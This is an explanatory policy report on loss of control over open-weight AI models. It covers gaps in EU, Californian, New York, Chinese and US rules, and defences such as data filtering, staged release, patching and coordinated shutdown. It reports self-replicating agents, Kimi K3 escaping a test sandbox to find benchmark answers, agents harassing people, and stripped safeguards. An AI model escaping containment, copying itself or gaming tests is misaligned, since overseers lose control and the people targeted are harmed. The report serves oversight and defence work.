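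The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, varies the concentration of AI development more directly, charting its scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated advanced development is. In "Plateau", from CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, AI runs short of useful data and American investment stalls. By 2027 the most interesting work is on smaller, cheaper models that people run locally. Many more people control their own AI, but AI never reaches general intelligence, so a takeover is unlikely.

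The Rogue Replication scenario therefore has dangerous AI but a fast takeoff that favours the labs, while Plateau has widespread AI that never becomes dangerous enough. A commenter on Dickson's post described an intermediate possibility where superintelligence takes so long to arrive that freely available AI of roughly human ability fills one role after another in the economy, culture and government. People could then lose control of their future without any one agent escaping or any one lab being in charge.

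## What laws aimed at frontier developers leave uncovered

Lawmakers, like scenario writers, have concentrated on the frontier labs. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States select models by the computing power used to train them, and two American laws also use the developer's revenue as a criterion. Most of the ways a loss of control could start outside the labs fall below these thresholds. In several of these cases, the laws require no one to prevent, report or stop the loss of control.

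### How the main rules choose whom to cover

The laws count training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

| Rule | Which models it covers | Who has the fullest duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP or if the Commission designates the model | Any provider of a model with "systemic risk" on the EU market | In force, with fines possible since August |
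| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Their developers, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Their developers, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| China's Interim Measures (2023) | Generative AI services, open and closed | Providers of the services | In force |
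| US testing framework | Closed models with leading abilities and national security risks | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Complete but unpublished |

#### The European Union

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, though only the EU's top court can interpret the Act with final authority. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

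The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the European Commission counts loss of control over the model as one such risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

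The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. But the Act reserves this category for models whose abilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. The developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP can therefore ask for it to be removed from the category by showing that it falls short of that level. This suits a law about the frontier, but a model able to copy itself onto other people's servers would keep that ability after better models come out.

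Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk level don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and foreign providers don't need a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Providers lose these exemptions if their licence makes very large users negotiate separate terms, as some newer Chinese licences do. For loss of control, the exemptions matter much less than the 10^25 threshold, because the duties they remove are mostly paperwork.

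Someone who alters another developer's model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working test is whether the alteration used more than a third of the original training compute.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a model, or started to, and has used or intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP to do so. All frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the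 risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user.

The reporting duty covers critical safety incidents, but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other grounds for reporting include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A model that copied itself to 50 servers and hurt nobody might not meet any of these grounds. EU rules are stricter, since the Commission treats a model's exfiltration of its own weights as a serious incident whether or not anyone is hurt.

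In the opening findings of California's law, legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". By January 1, 2027, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's law originally also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but an amendment removed that clause and replaced a test based on computing costs with California's revenue test. The maximum penalty for a first violation also fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that New York gives developers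 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

#### China and the American testing framework

China's 2023 Interim Measures apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that the measures deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on problems specific to advanced AI, such as testing for unexpected behaviour. Such rules suit a chatbot company better than an AI agent with no operator or customers.

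The White House completed a voluntary framework in August 2026 under which companies can give the government up to 30 days to review a model before release. It hasn't published the framework. Sources told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models and states that it does not restrict open models after their release. Many companies with less advanced systems also seemed likely to be left out. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that much of the industry doesn't know the thresholds, so a small developer may be unable to tell whether its model would qualify.

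The exclusion of open models may not last. According to an August 12 WIRED report cited by the Center for AI Safety, the White House planned to add them once they reached frontier-level ability. If that means matching the newest closed models, open models that stay some months behind would never qualify.

### The arithmetic for a derivative

Suppose a hobbyist trains a 27-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens of new examples. At six operations per weight for each token, that takes:

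6 × 27 billion × 100 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about $31 of H100 time at October's rental price. The EU's one-third test depends on the original model's training compute. If the original developer trained on 30 trillion tokens, a third of that training would be 10 trillion tokens, 100,000 times as many as the hobbyist used. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 FLOP for one with systemic risk.

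| Legal line | FLOP | How many times the hobbyist's training run |
|---|---|---|
| EU fallback test for modifying an ordinary model | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 2,000 |
| A third of the original training in this example | 1.6 × 10^24 | 100,000 |
| EU fallback test for modifying a systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 200,000 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | About 620,000 |
| California and New York | 10^26 | About 6.2 million |

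The European Commission deliberately set a high bar for treating people who modify a model as providers. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which spares thousands of people who adapt a model to summarise invoices or answer questions about gardening. But a small amount of training can greatly change a model's behaviour, as it did when Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code. In principle, a significant change in systemic risk could make the modifier a provider regardless of how much compute they used, but the one-third compute test gives modifiers little reason to check for such a change.

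### Five cases

The table lists who would have a duty under these rules. Ordinary law on hacking, fraud and negligence still applies, but it mostly takes effect after harm has occurred.

| Case | Prevent a loss of control | Report it | Stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable open-weight model below the thresholds | Nobody, unless the EU designates the model | Nobody | Nobody |
| Derivative | The original developer, if its model is above a threshold | The original developer, if it finds out | Nobody with the means to |
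| Hobbyist's agent | The model's developer, if its model is above a threshold | The same developer, for serious cases | In practice, the lab if the model is closed |
| Agent framework | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Decentralised compute network | The coordinator of a very large training run | The same coordinator | Nobody, for agents that only run on the network |

#### A capable model below the threshold

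Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four countries in Palisade's demonstration. A model of that size reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP only after training on about 62 trillion tokens, so it could easily fall short. Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, uses 104 billion weights for each token, so it would pass the EU's threshold at 16 trillion training tokens and California's at 160 trillion. If Moonshot trained it on tens of trillions, as is common for large models, K3 counts as a systemic risk in the EU but not as a frontier model in California.

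California encourages developers to report incidents involving models trained with less computing power, but doesn't require them to. Members of the public can also file reports, so a victim might alert the state even when the developer doesn't have to.

#### A derivative

California counts the compute used to train the original model towards a modified model's total, so a retrained version of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would still be a frontier model. But the person who retrained it would not be a frontier developer, because they would have used only a tiny part of that compute.

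The original developer may know nothing about the incident either. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, she wrote in a memo that a developer could describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting on a model modified by an unconnected person, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This concession is fair, but it means the state could receive a report containing very little information.

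#### A hobbyist's agent

If an agent calls a lab's closed model, the lab has duties for that model and can cut off the agent. Even so, the agents that attacked a Matplotlib volunteer and removed a gym customer from a waitlist would not have met California's test for a reportable loss of control, because they injured nobody.

If a hobbyist runs an agent on downloaded weights, only the hobbyist is in a position to notice a problem. The EU's duties for models apply to whoever develops a model and supplies it commercially, so they don't cover a hobbyist running someone else's model at home.

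#### An agent framework

OpenClaw has no weights and used no training compute, so a compute threshold cannot cover it. The EU also regulates complete AI systems according to their use, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), minimal-risk systems are unregulated and the rules for high-risk uses apply only from December 2027. A general tool for running errands would probably not count as high-risk, even if some users gave it a bank card and left it unsupervised.

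#### A decentralised compute network

When a consortium develops a model, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider. Volunteers trained Covenant-72B over the internet using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is enough to make it general-purpose but about a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold. In California, if a thousand participants each contributed a thousandth of 10^26 FLOP, it might be hard to name any one person who had used that much.

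These thresholds don't apply to a network that only runs other people's models, because it doesn't develop any. Similarly, when a developer uploads its model to someone else's repository, the Commission regards the developer as the provider, so the repository doesn't have a provider's duties.

### Why training compute is a weakening guide

Lawmakers had good reasons for using compute thresholds. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present. Thresholds also spare small firms the cost of elaborate tests to find out whether a law applies to them.

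The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, by about sixfold a year by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and drop below the EU's 10^25 threshold about three months later. The law would then cover the first models with the ability but not the later ones trained with less compute, which outsiders are most likely to run.

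Distillation widens the gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must count the compute it uses to generate private training data but not the compute that went into the model producing the data. Suppose a teacher model the size of K3 writes a trillion tokens, and a 27-billion-weight student trains on them:

writing the data: 2 × 104 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP

training the student: 6 × 27 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP

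The total is 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/27 of the systemic-risk threshold, even if training the teacher took 10^26. A student usually learns only part of what its teacher can do, so the teacher's training compute shouldn't count in full, but leaving it out entirely is hard to justify. New York's original clause would have avoided this problem for students of frontier models.

Developers and users can also use more compute when they run a model. A model may do better if it reasons for longer, or if an operator runs it ten times and keeps the best answer. The EU's compute total covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment, so a hobbyist can use a lot of compute to run a model without adding to that total.

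Thresholds can also catch too many models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). France and Germany had already pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, K3 would probably fall below it, along with the European models.

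Laws could instead classify models by what they can do. A proposal in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* combines scores from several benchmarks into one measure of ability. This would catch an efficient small model that a compute threshold misses. But the suggested benchmarks cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, and Kimi K3's results show how badly a general score can predict a specific skill like hacking. Developers would also have a reason to keep their models' scores just below the threshold.

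Regulators need honest figures, whatever measure a law uses. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

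### Whether duties on the original developer are enough

Supporters of these laws can reply that the laws don't need to regulate every hobbyist. One base model may have thousands of derivatives, and a duty on its developer affects all of them. The EU requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, which should include the risk that someone will remove its safeguards. The Commission's one-third test likewise rests on the assumption that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes.

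This works until the model is released. A developer that expects people to remove the safeguards can test a version without them, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or keep the weights private. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release because monitoring afterwards is so difficult.

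The same duties lose most of their effect after a model is released. The Commission can ask a provider to recall a model from the market, but a recall would not affect copies people had already downloaded. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models despite an explicit ban in the licence.

Incident reporting has a similar weakness. The EU's rule about a model removing its own weights suits weights that a lab keeps private. An agent that copies public weights to a rented server takes nothing the developer was guarding, and the developer cannot see it happen. The reply also depends on the law covering the original developer, which may not be true of any model in the 27-billion-weight class.

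Upstream duties protect against models that their developers could have recognised as dangerous. They protect much less against faults that appear later or that someone else adds. Review before release is therefore the most valuable step for an open model, but the American framework left open models out of it.

### The dispute over open weights

American politicians have mostly argued about who makes open models, with much less attention to who controls the agents that run on them.

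In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. The chairmen compare the spread of these models to that of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They think the models will be harder to remove, because people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

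The report's security argument is more relevant here. According to the report, anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars of computing. The report also describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a free Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. That was misuse, but it involved an agent framework and an open model, and the frontier laws don't handle either well.

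The report goes too far in saying that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in hacking, since its example is a model that matched an American one from five months earlier. The comparison with Huawei is also imperfect, because a downloaded model can run without any connection to its maker. The weights could still contain a hidden flaw, though, and the report is right that ordinary tests may miss it.

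*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the chairmen's proposals, which include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. These steps could reduce dependence on China, but they would do little about loss of control, because nobody can recall a released American open model either.

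Supporters of open models had made their case in July, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that more than 50 companies signed it, including several that use Chinese models, which the White House was reportedly considering banning at the time. The signatories argue that open models give businesses wider access to AI, encourage competition and help defenders. They don't ask for every model to be open, and would keep the largest models for "genuine frontier problems".

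The newsletter replies that attackers generally have the advantage, since a vaccine designed after an attack would come too late for many victims. The letter's distinction between specialised and frontier models would ease this worry if the specialised ones stayed harmless, but that is hard to count on when open models are only months behind the frontier at hacking. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate its own break-in supports the signatories, though GLM-5.2 is a fairly large general model.

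Several bills were before Congress in the second half of 2026:

| Bill | What it would do | How it would apply to open weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Make covered developers able to slow, suspend or shut down a covered system | No developer could do this for copies that others had downloaded |
| Frontier Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Let the government suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | It could delay a release but not undo one |
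| Banks and Schiff's bill on distillation | Try to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models | It might lengthen the capability lag |
| Bill to promote American open models | Encourage their use and publicise the risks of Chinese ones | It would change which open models people run |

The AI Kill Switch Act would force the hardest choice, which is whether to cover open-weight models. If it did, developers could comply only by not publishing the weights, which would amount to a ban on open-weight models above whatever threshold the law set. If it exempted them, it would apply only to systems that someone can already switch off.

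The last bill in the table moved forward in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, and they will decide what to take up next.

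## Ways to prevent or contain a loss of control in open models

Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Before release, the developer can limit what the model learns and decide whether to publish it. After release, prevention depends mostly on software makers and on the companies that rent out chips and host models. Experiments show that developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model, but the general skills a runaway agent would use are much harder to remove.

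### Filtering the training data

Safety training teaches a model to withhold dangerous information, but outsiders who have the weights can undo that training. Filtering removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stricter filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons, which removed more than 8% of the documents. A gentler version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged in the last part of the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

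The filtered models did no better than about chance on questions about the deleted topics when they could not compare the possible answers, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had. But the attack took only 17 hours on two chips, which rent for roughly $100 over that time, so a determined outsider could afford to continue for much longer.

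Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer. An agent with web search could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic, made the model worse at using the passages. No combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied passages.

Filtering training data works better against biological weapons than against loss of control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that filtering can work for whole scientific fields but not for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. An agent needs to install software, move files and manage servers to copy itself, but filtering out those skills would make a model a poor programming assistant. Bad goals are no easier to filter out, since even training on harmless aesthetic preferences has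 produced some misaligned answers. Adding text about well-behaved AIs may help more, as it did in the small models that Tice and colleagues trained.

#### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training because it did not want to raise the level of hacking ability that anyone could download. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

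| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts raised the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed from 9.5% to 19%. They also kept it below DeepSeek's model on this test, as Moonshot intended. But K3.1 Pro still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, and anyone who wanted a model that was better at hacking could download DeepSeek's.

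The cuts probably had a limited effect because they came late. According to Kimi's launch announcement, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training on top, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Much of the new training was in programming, which also helps with finding and exploiting software flaws.

In August, K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Removing material about hacking from a model's training data may make it worse at escaping this way, but there is no reason to expect the model to be less inclined to cheat.

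### Training that resists tampering

Developers can also try to train a model so that later training will not easily restore what they removed. Inventors of such methods often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples. *Open Technical Problems* reports that even the best methods fail within several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. At the speed of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, 300 steps would take half an hour and cost about $3. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

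Even training on harmless data can break some of these defences. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while filtering kept working. This matters for loss of control because a small firm adapting a model to its own business could remove a safeguard without meaning to or noticing.

Blocking all retraining would make the model useless to people who want to adapt it, so a developer would have to block only harmful changes. The insecure-code experiments show how hard it is to predict which changes will be harmful.

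### Release in stages

A developer can offer a model through its own service first, study how people use it and publish the weights later. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners had access during the delay. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

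The delay did not produce strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, bypassed them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest models for hacking.

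Tests during the delay should include attempts to retrain the model, because outsiders will try to do so. *Open Technical Problems* identified only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had published such tests as of March 2026. Another intermediate step is to publish most of a model and keep a few layers on the developer's servers. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers.

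The main benefit of releasing a model in stages is that the developer can still decide not to publish the weights if tests reveal a problem. If it will publish them regardless of the results, releasing in stages only gives it a few weeks to warn people.

### Using the lag to prepare

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers have something similar without safeguards. The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, which selected defenders got in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3, an open model with similar skills, was released within five months.

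Mozilla used the time well. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

In four to seven months, other software makers could do similar work, and cloud companies could agree on how to warn one another about a runaway agent and could rehearse a joint response. Legislation is slower; New York's RAISE Act, for example, takes effect at least a year after the governor signed it.

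Defenders cannot use the whole lag, because somebody has to recognise the danger first and fixes take time to reach users:

usable time = lag − time to recognise the danger − time for fixes to reach users

If, for illustration, the lag is six months, recognising the danger takes one month and updates take two months to spread, defenders have three months to find and fix the flaws. With a four-month lag, they would have only one month. A lab that reported a dangerous ability before releasing the model would give them more time. Devices whose makers no longer issue updates would remain vulnerable however long the lag was.

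For abilities other than hacking, such as self-replication, defenders don't know how long they would have, because nobody has measured the lag.

### Patching faster

Defenders still have to fix flaws after a capable open model comes out, and each fix can help attackers. Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix before the update reaches Firefox users. During the time in between, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix, work out the flaw and exploit it.

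In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. For each version, the model had up to 48 hours to build an attack, using only information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six, building web pages that could read a file on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

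Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work overall, including building a realistic test environment. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about another $100,000 in spending. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27 after the researchers reported it.

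Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week. Suppose fixes become public evenly through the week, each goes into the next update, and everyone installs it immediately. An attacker who needs 48 hours to turn a public fix into an exploit would finish before the update for five fixes in seven, and one who needs 12 hours would do so for 13 in 14.

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. That would help, but attackers can also compare the compiled program before and after an update. Anthropic had Mythos Preview study 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and it built eight complete attacks.

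A self-copying agent would mostly need flaws in servers, which it could attack without waiting for somebody to visit a web page. The Firefox results don't show how quickly GLM-5.3 could build attacks on servers, but server owners who take weeks to install updates would give it much more time.

### Checks by cloud companies and model hosts

Companies that rent out chips could verify customers' identities and watch for signs of a runaway agent. A rule covering rentals of eight or more data-centre chips would apply to almost anyone renting hardware for Kimi K3 and would affect few hobbyists. It would not cover a model with 27 billion weights, which fits on a gaming card. An agent could also evade the rule by breaking into machines, paying a person to rent them or finding a company in a country without the rule.

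If an agent copies only its text files, companies that host open models could close its account and share identifying details so that it could not simply move to a competitor. Current practice is not encouraging, since no provider that Ament and colleagues used for their Firefox work, including Z.ai, refused or blocked it. They had described the work as a security exercise.

Better checks by hosts would at least raise a runaway agent's costs, since renting enough H100s for Kimi K3 costs more than 30 times as much as heavy use of a hosted GLM-5.2. An agent that lost access to every host would have to pay for its own chips, steal them or switch to a smaller model.

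### Tracing derivatives

When investigators seize a rogue agent's weights, they may want to know which public model it came from. Developers can build a watermark, or hidden identifying pattern, into their models' weights. Researchers can compare the weights of different models to reconstruct their family tree, and use statistical tests to judge whether two models were trained independently. If the agent's fault came from its base model, investigators could warn people who run other models derived from that base.

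Tracing would not stop the agent, and most tracing methods require investigators to have a copy of the weights. Some watermarks depend on the software that turns the model's calculations into text, so a user can switch them off. According to *Open Technical Problems*, watermarks in the weights still involve a trade-off between being hard to remove and being hard to notice.

### Shutting down a spreading agent

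To stop an agent from spreading, defenders have to shut each copy down before it makes, on average, one more. If an agent succeeds in 19% of its attempts, as Qwen3.5-122B did against Palisade's first target, and each attempt takes 45 minutes, they have about four hours:

1 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 5.3 attempts, and 5.3 × 45 minutes ≈ 4 hours

Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, long enough for a copy to make 320 attempts to spread. If defenders took that long to stop each copy, the population would shrink only if fewer than about one attempt in 320 succeeded. In practice they would have more time, because real targets are harder to find and attack than Palisade's. Patching and shutdown work best together, because patching gives defenders more time to shut down each copy. If better security cut the success rate from 19% to 1%, they would have about three days instead of four hours.

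A shutdown plan would need several groups to act at almost the same time. Cloud companies would have to disconnect the agent's machines while model hosts blocked its requests, payment companies froze its money, and owners of compromised computers fixed the flaw that let it in. If they acted one after another, surviving copies could move to places that defenders had already searched. Police would also need to keep looking afterwards, because the agent could return, as the Emotet botnet did after its takedown.

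### Whether governments could restrict open models worldwide

Governments could try to keep dangerous models from the public. In *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, Dickson doubts they could do this quickly without a catastrophe to motivate them. He does not favour regulating open models now, but says people who propose a future ban underestimate what it would involve.

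The restrictions would have to apply almost everywhere, because one escape could affect the whole world and companies could move their work to an unregulated country. Dickson thinks at least the United States, the European Union, China and Russia would need to cooperate. They would also have to agree within the capability lag, which is now shorter than the year or so the essay assumed. Even then, someone might leak a closed model.

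Enforcement is the most troubling part of restricting access to open models. People still share pirated films and software despite decades of laws against it, and illegal images of child abuse remain widely available despite severe penalties. Dickson infers that removing nearly all public access to a model would take extreme penalties and surveillance, and doubts that the public would accept either.

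Governments could limit access to chips, which may be easier to control than files. A commenter on the essay cites *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which the main protection against weaker groups is that they lack the computing power to run models. Another commenter objects that getting instructions for a weapon takes very little computing. This is a good objection about misuse, but limits on chips would matter more for preventing a takeover, which would probably need many agents working for a long time.

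#### Controlling large training runs

The best answer to the enforcement problem is to regulate the few organisations that can train a dangerous model, because governments would not then have to watch the millions of people who might download one. A 90-day training run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 H100 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second. A cluster of that size is hard to hide, and governments could require its operator to pass safety tests before publishing any weights.

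This would work less well over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, the cluster that a developer needs shrinks quickly:

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | About 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | About 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 890 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | About 150 |

The computing power in the last row is slightly less than was used to train Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet. Controls on large training runs might therefore delay public access to an ability by two or three years, much longer than the present lag, though distillation could shorten the delay.

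The United States and China would still have to agree on these controls, since developers in both countries publish capable models. The controls also would not affect weights that are already public. The commenter on *We Have No Plan* who warned that people can bring out new abilities in old models proposes that governments judge models by training compute and by how well they predict text. Another replies that it is already too late to ban Llama 3, and would instead restrict models that can replicate and adapt on their own. Training compute is easier to check before release than the ability to replicate and adapt, but a compute limit low enough to cover every model that might later become dangerous would also ban many harmless ones.

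### What the restrictions would cost

Public weights are useful for safety research, including some of AISI's own. A registration scheme for researchers could preserve part of this benefit, but it would favour people at well-known institutions.

Restrictions could also weaken competition and defence. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. Z.ai has a commercial interest in that argument, but Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in supports it.

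Some measures would reduce privacy more than others. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers does not have to send patient records to another company. Identity checks on large chip rentals would not change this, but a ban on possessing the model's weights would prevent the hospital from running it. Enforcing the ban could also mean inspecting private computers.

Nathan Lambert of Interconnects thinks the evidence for a ban is weak. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to the model. That counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used. The evidence supports short delays and checks on large clusters, which place little burden on most users, more strongly than it supports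 a ban, which would burden everyone and might still fail.
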